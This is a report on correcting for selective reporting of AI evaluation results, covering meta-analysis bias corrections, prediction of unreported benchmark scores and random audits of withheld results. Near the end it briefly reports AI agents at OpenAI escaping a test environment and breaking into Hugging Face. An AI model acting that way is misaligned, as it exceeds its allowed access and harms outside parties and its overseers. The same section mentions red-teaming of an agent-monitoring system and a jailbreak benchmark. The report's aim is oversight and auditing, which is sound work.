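Under the latest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still shares private scores only with the developer, which can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score. Readers still don't know how many versions a developer tried, so they should be most careful with preliminary scores. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before a model's release with 2,000 from after it, 60% of any advantage the model gained by luck in the earlier votes remains.

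## Correcting a body of published studies

When many teams study the same safety question, such as whether chatbots persuade people better than humans do, no single developer decides what the public sees. Published studies can still mislead because researchers and journals prefer striking results, a tendency called publication bias. It usually favours statistically significant results, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no effect.

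Suppose 20 studies of a question have been published, and 16 of them found a significant effect. If a non-significant study is a quarter as likely to be published as a significant one, the 4 published non-significant studies represent 16 conducted. About 12 are missing, and including them lowers the significant share from 80% to 50% (16 out of 32).

| Chance of publication, relative to a significant study | Non-significant studies carried out | Missing | Significant share |
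|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Half | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| A quarter | 16 | 12 | 50% |
| A tenth | 40 | 36 | 29% |

The table assumes that every significant study was published, so its counts of missing studies are minimums. The estimate of 12 missing studies is also uncertain by about seven either way, because it is based on four publications. The ratio is a larger source of uncertainty, and several of the methods below are meant to infer it from the published studies.

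### Effect sizes and averages

To combine studies that used different scales, analysts convert each result to an effect size. A common one is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. When the effect is modest and each group has *n* people, the standard error of *g* is about √(2/*n*). A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so small studies need large effects to reach significance.

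The last column below shows what happens if the true effect is 0.20 everywhere and only significant positive results are published.

| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant effect | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A meta-analysis averages the effects and gives precise studies more weight. In the random-effects version, the true effect may vary between studies, with a standard deviation of *τ*. With *y*ᵢ as the effect in study *i* and *s*ᵢ as its standard error,

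average = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1/(*s*ᵢ² + *τ*²)

Allowing for real differences between studies is usually sensible, but it gives more influence to small studies, whose published results are the most inflated. A study with 800 people per group gets 16 times the weight of one with 50 if *τ*, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, is zero, but less than twice the weight if *τ* is 0.2.

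### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, precise studies cluster near the average and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides, in the shape of a funnel. Publication bias removes one side of the wide end. Egger's test checks for this by fitting

effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

and asking whether *b* differs from zero.

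An uneven funnel can have causes other than publication bias. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, gives the example of an effective but expensive treatment that researchers can afford to test only in small studies. In AI research, a small study might use skilled human attackers and a large one an automated script, and the small one would then find more failures because its attackers were better. Mathur adds that attributing an uneven funnel to publication bias assumes that publication favours large effects rather than significant ones, and that the largest studies are unaffected. The test is also unreliable when there are few studies or when their true effects vary widely.

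Trim-and-fill uses the funnel plot to correct the average. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the funnel is symmetrical, finds the centre, puts the studies back, and adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side. This works if the missing studies mirror the removed ones. They often don't when publication depends on statistical significance, and if true effects vary widely, the method may detect no missing studies.

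### Regression on the standard error

PET-PEESE uses the slope in the funnel to estimate the effect in an infinitely large study. PET, the precision-effect test, fits the same line as Egger's test and uses *a*, the predicted effect at a standard error of zero, as its estimate. PEESE replaces the standard error with its square. The usual rule is to report the PEESE estimate if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero at the 10% level, and the PET estimate otherwise.

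If the true effect is 0.20 and there are equal numbers of studies at each of the three sizes above, PET gives about 0.10 and PEESE about 0.18. PEESE is closer because publication bias barely affects the large studies, so the relationship between reported effect and standard error is curved. But with few studies, PET's estimate may not be statistically significant, and the rule would then give 0.10.

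Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* that PET-PEESE estimates vary a lot, especially with ten or fewer studies, very large differences between true effects, or uniformly small samples. They apply PET-PEESE to nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense the future. PET gave a significant effect of −0.18, which would mean that people sense the future wrongly. Because that effect was significant, the method switched to PEESE, which gave 0.02.

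### Selection models

A selection model describes the publication process directly. In the version associated with the statisticians Vevea and Hedges, the analyst divides p-values into bands, such as above and below 0.05, and gives each band a relative chance of publication, *ω*. If *f*(*y*) is how often studies of a given size would find the effect *y*, the published ones follow

*ω*(*y*)*f*(*y*) / (average of *ω* over all results such studies would find)

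A computer then searches for the average effect, the spread *τ* and the values of *ω* that best fit the published studies. When *ω* is known, the simplest correction is to count each study 1/*ω* times, which is the inverse-probability weighting used earlier for surveys.

The distribution of published results helps to identify *ω*. Suppose all 20 studies in the example have a standard error of 0.10. About four significant results would be published for every non-significant one if the true effect were 0.20 and non-significant results were a quarter as likely to appear, or if the true effect were 0.28 and there were no publication bias. With the bias, results would cluster just past the significance threshold, and the significant ones would average 0.28. Without it, the significant ones would average about 0.32. That gap is only about twice the standard error of an average of 16 such results,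 so 20 studies can barely separate the two explanations, and variation in true effects would make separating them even harder.

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proposes estimating the chances of publication either from a collection of studies, as above, or from systematic replications. Replications help because, without selective publication, an original study and a replication of the same size are interchangeable, so cases where only the original is significant should be about as common as cases where only the replication is. If only the original is significant in eight cases and only the replication in two, significant originals were probably about four times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

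Most selection models need many studies to work well, and they assume that true effects follow a normal distribution and that studies are independent. They also work poorly when there is p-hacking, which means analysing the same data in different ways until a result is significant, much as a developer might report the best of several attempts. Mathur notes that p-hacking combined with publication bias can make the standard corrections badly wrong in either direction.

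### How the methods compare

R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* describes a large simulation in which Evan Carter, Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues generated artificial sets of psychology studies with known true effects. The uncorrected random-effects average did best when there was no publication bias. With publication bias, both that average and the trim-and-fill correction gave false positives in close to 100% of cases where no effect existed.

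The methods can give opposite results on real data. Carter's team also analysed research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. According to Replication Index's *Carter et al. (2019): Simulation #136* (2025), PET-PEESE gave an average effect of −0.27 and a selection model gave 0.33. A researcher who favoured either conclusion could defend choosing the method that supports it.

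Bartoš and colleagues average across correction methods, which can give different answers. Their RoBMA method fits 36 models that differ in whether they include a real effect, variation between studies and publication bias. The models that include publication bias represent it with selection models or with the PET or PEESE regressions. RoBMA weights each model in proportion to its prior probability and how well it predicted the data. For Bem's experiments, the selection models alone gave an average effect of 0.10 and the regressions alone gave 0.01. The combined estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.21.

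One study tested robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) and other methods on 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered replication by many laboratories. Journals had accepted the replications before the results were known, so publication bias should not affect them.

| Method | Average estimate, as a multiple of the replications' | Typical error in a single case |
|---|---|---|
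| No correction | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| Selection model with one cutoff | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Andrews and Kasy, second version | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| RoBMA | 1.2 | 0.16 |

The second version of Andrews and Kasy's method produced an answer in only 5 of the 15 cases, so its row can't be compared with the others. RoBMA looks best overall, although its developers ran the comparison and it covered only 15 cases. RoBMA was also cautious. In 12 of the 15 cases, its results were inconclusive about whether an effect existed. Mathur cites simulations in which RoBMA did worse than no correction when p-hacking was present.

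The replications may also be the wrong standard. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (2022), Lewis, Mathur and colleagues reanalysed 13 of the 15 cases after discarding every significant result in the expected direction. In 8 of the 13, the average effect in the remaining studies was still larger than the effect in the replication, so publication bias of the kind they modelled cannot explain the whole gap in those cases. They suggest that researchers often adapt materials to their own participants, whereas the replications used standard materials everywhere. A method that "overestimates" in the table may therefore have corrected properly for bias but estimated a different quantity from the one the replications measured.

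### Publication bias in research on AI

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Egger's test indicated an asymmetric funnel plot, but trim-and-fill added no studies, and they concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. That conclusion is too reassuring, because trim-and-fill performs poorly in simulations. Journals may also favour striking results in either direction, whether AI beats humans or fails to persuade. The funnel plot can then stay symmetrical even though unremarkable results in the middle are missing.

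They also dropped four papers that lacked the necessary statistics, which the authors did not provide when asked. A funnel plot cannot show the effect of leaving those papers out.

A year later, *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to repeat the analysis. The agents selected five of the original seven studies and three others, one of which the original lead author judged irrelevant. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automated a much larger synthesis of studies on whether people perform tasks better with generative AI. This question bears on how much human oversight adds.

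| Meta-analysis | Studies | Estimates | Average effect | Egger's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues, AI against human persuaders | 7 | 12 | 0.02 | p = 0.018 |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues, same question | 8 | 20 | 0.14 | p = 0.006 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, human with AI against human alone | 451 | 1,955 | 0.53 | p < 0.001 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, human with AI against the better of the two alone | 54 | 171 | −0.35 | p = 0.098 |

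The two persuasion estimates differ by 0.12. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the conclusions broadly similar because the gap is within a tolerance of 0.20, but the manual analysis found no significant difference and the automated one found that AI was more persuasive. Differences in which studies were included and how their results were extracted therefore changed the estimate as much as a substantial correction for publication bias would. Most of the models tested were old, and the manual review's search ended in May 2025.

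Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which leaves their analysis more exposed to publication bias than Hölbling's, which accepted preprints. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI. Trim-and-fill again added no studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues say that this doesn't settle whether publication bias is present. The pattern could also arise without publication bias. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, and if experiments with crowdworkers tend to be larger, that alone would make the funnel plot asymmetric.

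*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, used model averaging to estimate the probability of publication bias at 27%, down from a prior of 50%. Its adjusted effect estimate was 0.50, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to large.

### System cards and the worst case

These methods seldom work on system cards. Cards often give a percentage with no standard error. An analyst can estimate the error from the number of prompts, but the card may omit that number too. An attack-success rate of 3% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points on 100 prompts and 0.17 on 10,000. Even complete reporting would not help much if every developer used the same benchmark, because they would all run the same number of prompts. The standard errors would then be nearly equal, and there would be no funnel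 to examine. Developers are also more likely to care whether a score looks dangerous than whether it differs significantly from zero.

*Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) describes a method that doesn't require a funnel plot or an estimate of how strong the bias is. The analyst separates "affirmative" studies, which are significant in the favoured direction, from all the others, assumes that affirmative studies are some number of times as likely to be published, and gives the other studies that many times the weight. In the 20-study example, suppose the significant results average 0.28 and the others 0.12, for an uncorrected average of 0.25. If significant studies are four times as likely to be published, the corrected average is 0.20. They would have to be about 17 times as likely to bring it down to 0.15.

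If significant studies were infinitely more likely to be published, only the four non-significant studies would count, and the average would be 0.12. Mathur calls this the worst case and recommends calculating it routinely, because it requires only an ordinary meta-analysis of the non-affirmative studies. In 99 trials of needles for lumbar punctures, a newer design halved the risk of headache, and the 68 non-affirmative trials alone still showed a 29% reduction. For a class of cancer drugs, an apparent 18% reduction in the risk of progression or death disappeared in the non-affirmative trials alone. This does not prove that the drugs are useless, since real publication bias is rarely that extreme.

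For system cards, an analyst could replace statistical significance with a threshold that developers plausibly care about. Suppose 20 cards report attack-success rates on the same test. Sixteen are below 5% and average 2%, and the other four average 12%. The plain average is 4%. If developers are four times as likely to publish a rate below 5%, the corrected average is 7%, and in the worst case it is 12%. This method needs no standard errors, but it fails if no developer has published a rate above the threshold.

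It also assumes that developers are as likely to publish a very bad result as a mildly bad one, which is harder to defend for safety tests than for journal articles. A company might disclose a 6% attack-success rate and withhold a 40% one. The four published bad results would then be milder than the missing ones, and the true average could be above the supposed worst case of 12%.

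## Predicting unreported scores and checking them with a random audit

An analyst who knows which evaluations are missing can try to predict each missing score, not just their average. Tests overlap, so a model's results on some often indicate how it would do on others. But the predictions may be least accurate for the results that a developer chose to withhold. Inspecting a small random sample of the withheld results can correct that error.

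### Filling a gap in the table

Put the models in rows, the tests in columns and the scores in the cells. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing, explains such a table by giving each model an ability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. In this invented table, every slope is 1 and one score is missing.

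| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 50% | not reported |
| Model C | 50% | 25% | 10% |

With equal slopes, the ratio between two models' odds of success is the same on every test. Model A's odds are 9 to 1 on test 1 and 3 to 1 on test 2, and model B's are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so B's odds are a third of A's both times. On test 3, A's odds are 1 to 1, so B's should be 1 to 3, a score of 25%. A scored 15 and 25 points higher than B on the first two tests, so subtracting the average gap of 20 points from A's 50% on test 3 would instead give 30%.

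Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to all the scores in the table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. After dropping models with three or fewer scores, they had 1,324 scores, which fill about 19% of the table. The method fits the formula only to the scores that exist, without counting blanks as zeros, and then uses the fitted formula to predict every blank.

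Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. Its *Methodology* describes a version that adds Bayesian modelling to show how uncertain each ability estimate is. The index includes only models with at least four scores.

Ignoring missing scores is safe only if they are missing at random. A developer that reports only its model's four best results makes the model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, whose results are published "regardless of outcome". But its *Included benchmarks* lists 14 benchmarks, mostly older tests of knowledge and reasoning, for which the index uses scores reported by developers.

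Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of selective reporting by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which major developers had published scores and once from benchmarks on which they had not. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the frontier, and chance could easily explain the gap. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first group included every benchmark on which any of eight companies had ever published a score. The comparison therefore could not detect a company that published most of its scores on a benchmark and left out a bad one.

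### Allowing for more than one kind of ability

A single ability cannot describe a model that is good at coding and poor at interpreting images. Low-rank matrix completion gives each model and each test a few hidden numbers instead. With two of them, the prediction is

score = overall average + model's offset + test's offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The *u*s describe the model and the *v*s describe the test. If *u*₁ measures how much a model specializes in coding and *v*₁ measures how much a test's score depends on coding, their product raises the predicted score of a coding-focused model on a coding test. The "rank" is the number of such pairs.

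In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied this method to a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. Their program, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then finds the hidden numbers that best fit the known scores, uses them to fill the blanks, and converts the results back to the original scales. Predictions were most accurate with two pairs of hidden numbers. The first pair roughly measured general capability. The second separated kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web searching at the other.

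### How accurate the predictions are

Researchers test these methods by hiding scores they already have and predicting them from the rest. Ho and colleagues' formula had a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and recovered them with a median error of 4.6 points. Part of this gap comes from the different measures, because a median gives little weight to large errors. If the errors of Ho and colleagues' formula followed a normal distribution, their median size would be about 6.7 points.

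BenchPress can also indicate which predictions to trust. Its predictions are more accurate when a test has many scores, when scores on another test closely track them, and when the table includes recent models similar to the one being predicted. Among the fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

Predictions for new models are harder to judge. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models, training it only on models released earlier and revealing some of each new model's scores. They report a median error of 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement arises because they count every revealed score as a prediction with no error. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten would add ten zeros, and the median of all 21 errors would be the smallest of the 11 errors on unrevealed scores.

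*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) also predicts unreported scores, using models' answers to individual questions as well as their overall scores. Combining this method with low-rank completion reduced the error by up to 28%. However, outsiders rarely have models' answers to individual questions in a developer's private tests.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had GPT-5.5 predict hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt named the model and the test, and 4.7 points when it didn't. The names may help partly because GPT-5.5 has memorized published scores, which would not help it predict unpublished ones.

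### Gaps that are not random

None of these tests can check a prediction for a score that was never published, a weakness that *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers can only hide published scores, and choosing those at random makes the method look better than it is at predicting results a developer withheld.

Suppose a predictor is right on average across all of a developer's tests, and the actual failure rates are normally distributed around its predictions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The developer publishes 80% of the results that are better than predicted and 40% of those that are worse. The published failure rates then average 2.7 points below the predictions, and the withheld ones average 4.0 points above. A predictor trained only on the published results fits these lower rates,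 so it understates the withheld failure rates by 6.7 points on average. Yet if the analyst hides some published results at random and predicts them, the average error will be zero.

Missing scores also cluster in the parts of the table with the least information. The usual guarantees for matrix completion assume that gaps are random, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this assumption fails because popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented. They started with a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with under 8% of the cells filled, and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. Their 4.6-point error therefore applies to the better-documented part of the record. Their paper is also inconsistent about how much of that record developers control. It attributes about half of the scores to sources outside the model's developer in one place and about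 a fifth in another.

A private safety test may have no other scores to predict from. If one company has run its own bioweapons test on one model and published nothing, an analyst cannot estimate the test's difficulty, so neither method can predict the score. Scores for the company's earlier models on the same test would make a rough prediction possible.

### Why safety is harder to predict than ability

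Most benchmarks in these tables measure capability, which is often a poor guide to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a measure of general quality. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

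The relationship can also change as new models arrive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure for 21 models, but +0.07 for 19 models added later. A predictor trained on the first group would have applied a pattern that the second did not show. Developers still differed after the researchers controlled for capability, so an analyst should probably include the developer when predicting a safety score. BenchPress, by contrast, lost little accuracy when it could not use other models from the same developer.

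The link between capability and safety is stronger in some settings. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally behaved more safely when carrying out long tasks on a computer. This result excludes attempts that failed to run properly, and high capability still did not guarantee safe behaviour.

Other safety scores may be better predictors than ability, but only if they measure the same kind of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks of the same ability tended to rank models consistently, while benchmarks with the same safety label often did not. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and found that one hidden factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. In the small complete blocks of the BenchPress table, a single factor explained 78% to 90%.

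Analysts can use the three safety factors to choose which scores to predict from. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, were positively correlated. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, belonged to a factor almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse. An analyst with a missing HarmBench score should therefore look at SORRY-Bench before TruthfulQA or a mathematics test.

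### Correcting predictions with a random audit

Predictions that are wrong on average can still be useful if an auditor can measure how wrong they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to do this. For a list of withheld results,

estimate = average prediction over all withheld results + average of (true − predicted) in the audit

Suppose a developer withheld 100 evaluations, and an analyst predicts failure rates for them that average 12%. An auditor draws 20 at random and reads the actual results. In these 20, the true failure rates average 5 points higher than the predictions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimated average failure rate for all 100 is therefore 12 + 5 = 17%.

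With *s* as the standard deviation of the prediction errors, *n* as the number audited and *N* as the number withheld, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n* − 1/*N*) = 1.96 × 10 × √(1/20 − 1/100) = 3.9 points

so the true average is probably between 13% and 21%. The original formula has a further term for chance variation in the average prediction. It disappears here because the analyst has a prediction for every withheld result. If the developer also published 200 evaluations with an average failure rate of 8%, the rate for all 300 is 11%, give or take 1.3 points.

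The random draw removes the bias however bad the predictions are, but good predictions make the estimate more precise. If true failure rates vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 20 audited results without predictions would give a margin of nearly 10 points, and the auditor would have to read 61 results to reduce it to 3.9.

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation under the name "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. It is also the doubly robust formula from the section on reweighting, except that the auditor sets the chance that each result is seen, so nobody has to estimate it. When every prediction is the same number, the method reduces to Hansen and Hurwitz's follow-up of nonrespondents. The predictions must not depend on the audited results, so the analyst should record the predictions before the auditor draws the sample.

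Very poor predictions can make the margin wider than if the analyst had ignored them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that gives the predictions an adjustable weight, *λ*. Rearranged for a fixed list of withheld results, it becomes

estimate = average true rate in the audit + *λ* × (average prediction for all − average prediction in the audit)

The analyst now uses the predictions only to correct for an audit that happened to draw unusually easy or hard evaluations. If the audited evaluations have an average prediction of 11% and an average true rate of 16%, the estimate is 17% when this correction gets full weight, 16.5% with half weight and 16% with none. All three estimates are unbiased if the analyst fixes the weight in advance, and a well-chosen weight gives a margin of error no wider than the audit alone would give.

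The auditor can also sample more heavily from the most worrying areas. Suppose 40 of the withheld evaluations concern biology and 60 concern other subjects, and the auditor draws 12 biology evaluations and 8 others. If the predictions are 8 points too low in biology and 3 points too low elsewhere, the correction is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 points. A plain average over the 20 audited results would give 6, because it overrepresents biology.

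An audit of this size estimates an average well but can easily miss rare but severe dangers. If three of the 100 withheld evaluations found a severe danger, a simple random draw of 20 would miss all three about half the time. A regulator who cares mostly about such cases should ask to see every result above a danger threshold, and use the random audit to check whether the developer has disclosed them all.

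### When the developer chooses the sample

The guarantee disappears if the developer picks the evaluations. Suppose it offers 20 from the half of its withheld results that look best compared with the predictions. If the errors are normally distributed, the true rates in that half average 3 points below the predictions, whereas those in the full set average 5 points above. The estimate becomes 9%, and because results within one half vary less, the calculated margin of error shrinks to about 2.4 points. The auditor would report a range of roughly 7% to 11%, which looks more precise than the random audit's range but excludes the true rate of 17%.

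A developer can also influence a random draw, by leaving tests off the list or blocking access to some of the results drawn. It should hand over the full list before anyone knows which entries the auditor will choose, and the analyst should include refusals in the calculation. If the developer blocks 5 of the 20 results, and the other 15 again average 5 points above the predictions, the analyst can set worst-case bounds by assuming that the five blocked scores are all 0% or all 100%. If the predictions for those five average 11%, the estimate for all 100 results could range from 13% to 38%, before allowing for sampling error.

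### Who can inspect unpublished results

An outsider needs access to a developer's internal records to carry out such an audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees, including to infrastructure, staff, documents and the results of earlier assessments. The company would have to explain any refusal of access. It could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the removals mattered to their conclusions. Access on request is not itself a random audit, but these terms would permit one if the evaluators asked for the full list of assessments and drew a random sample from it themselves.

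METR has done two assessments of this kind, and neither sampled withheld evaluations. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

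*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. Across eight openly downloadable models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% on ordinary prompts to 18.7% under attack. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, publishes a summary but withholds the attack prompts and code. It keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review under controlled conditions.

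That access could support a random audit of the grading. AI judges scored the responses, and Maple and colleagues found that such judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. An auditor could have people grade a random sample of responses, treat the AI grades as predictions of the human grades, and use the average difference between the two to correct the published rates. The audit would provide no information about other tests that the models' developers ran themselves.

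Recent laws and codes give outsiders some access, but the duties below do not require a random sample of a developer's unpublished results. Charnock and colleagues quote the European and Illinois provisions.

| Jurisdiction | Duty | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models | New results from outside testers |
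| California | SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results | A summary only |
| Illinois | SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its requirements | A check on compliance |

The European duty adds independent tests but does not require access to the developer's own files. The EU's AI Act separately allows the European Commission to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, so the Commission could ask for a full list of evaluations and choose from it at random. In California, the developer writes the summary and so chooses what to include. The Illinois auditor is independent, but a developer can comply with every requirement and still have a much higher failure rate in its unpublished evaluations than in its published ones.
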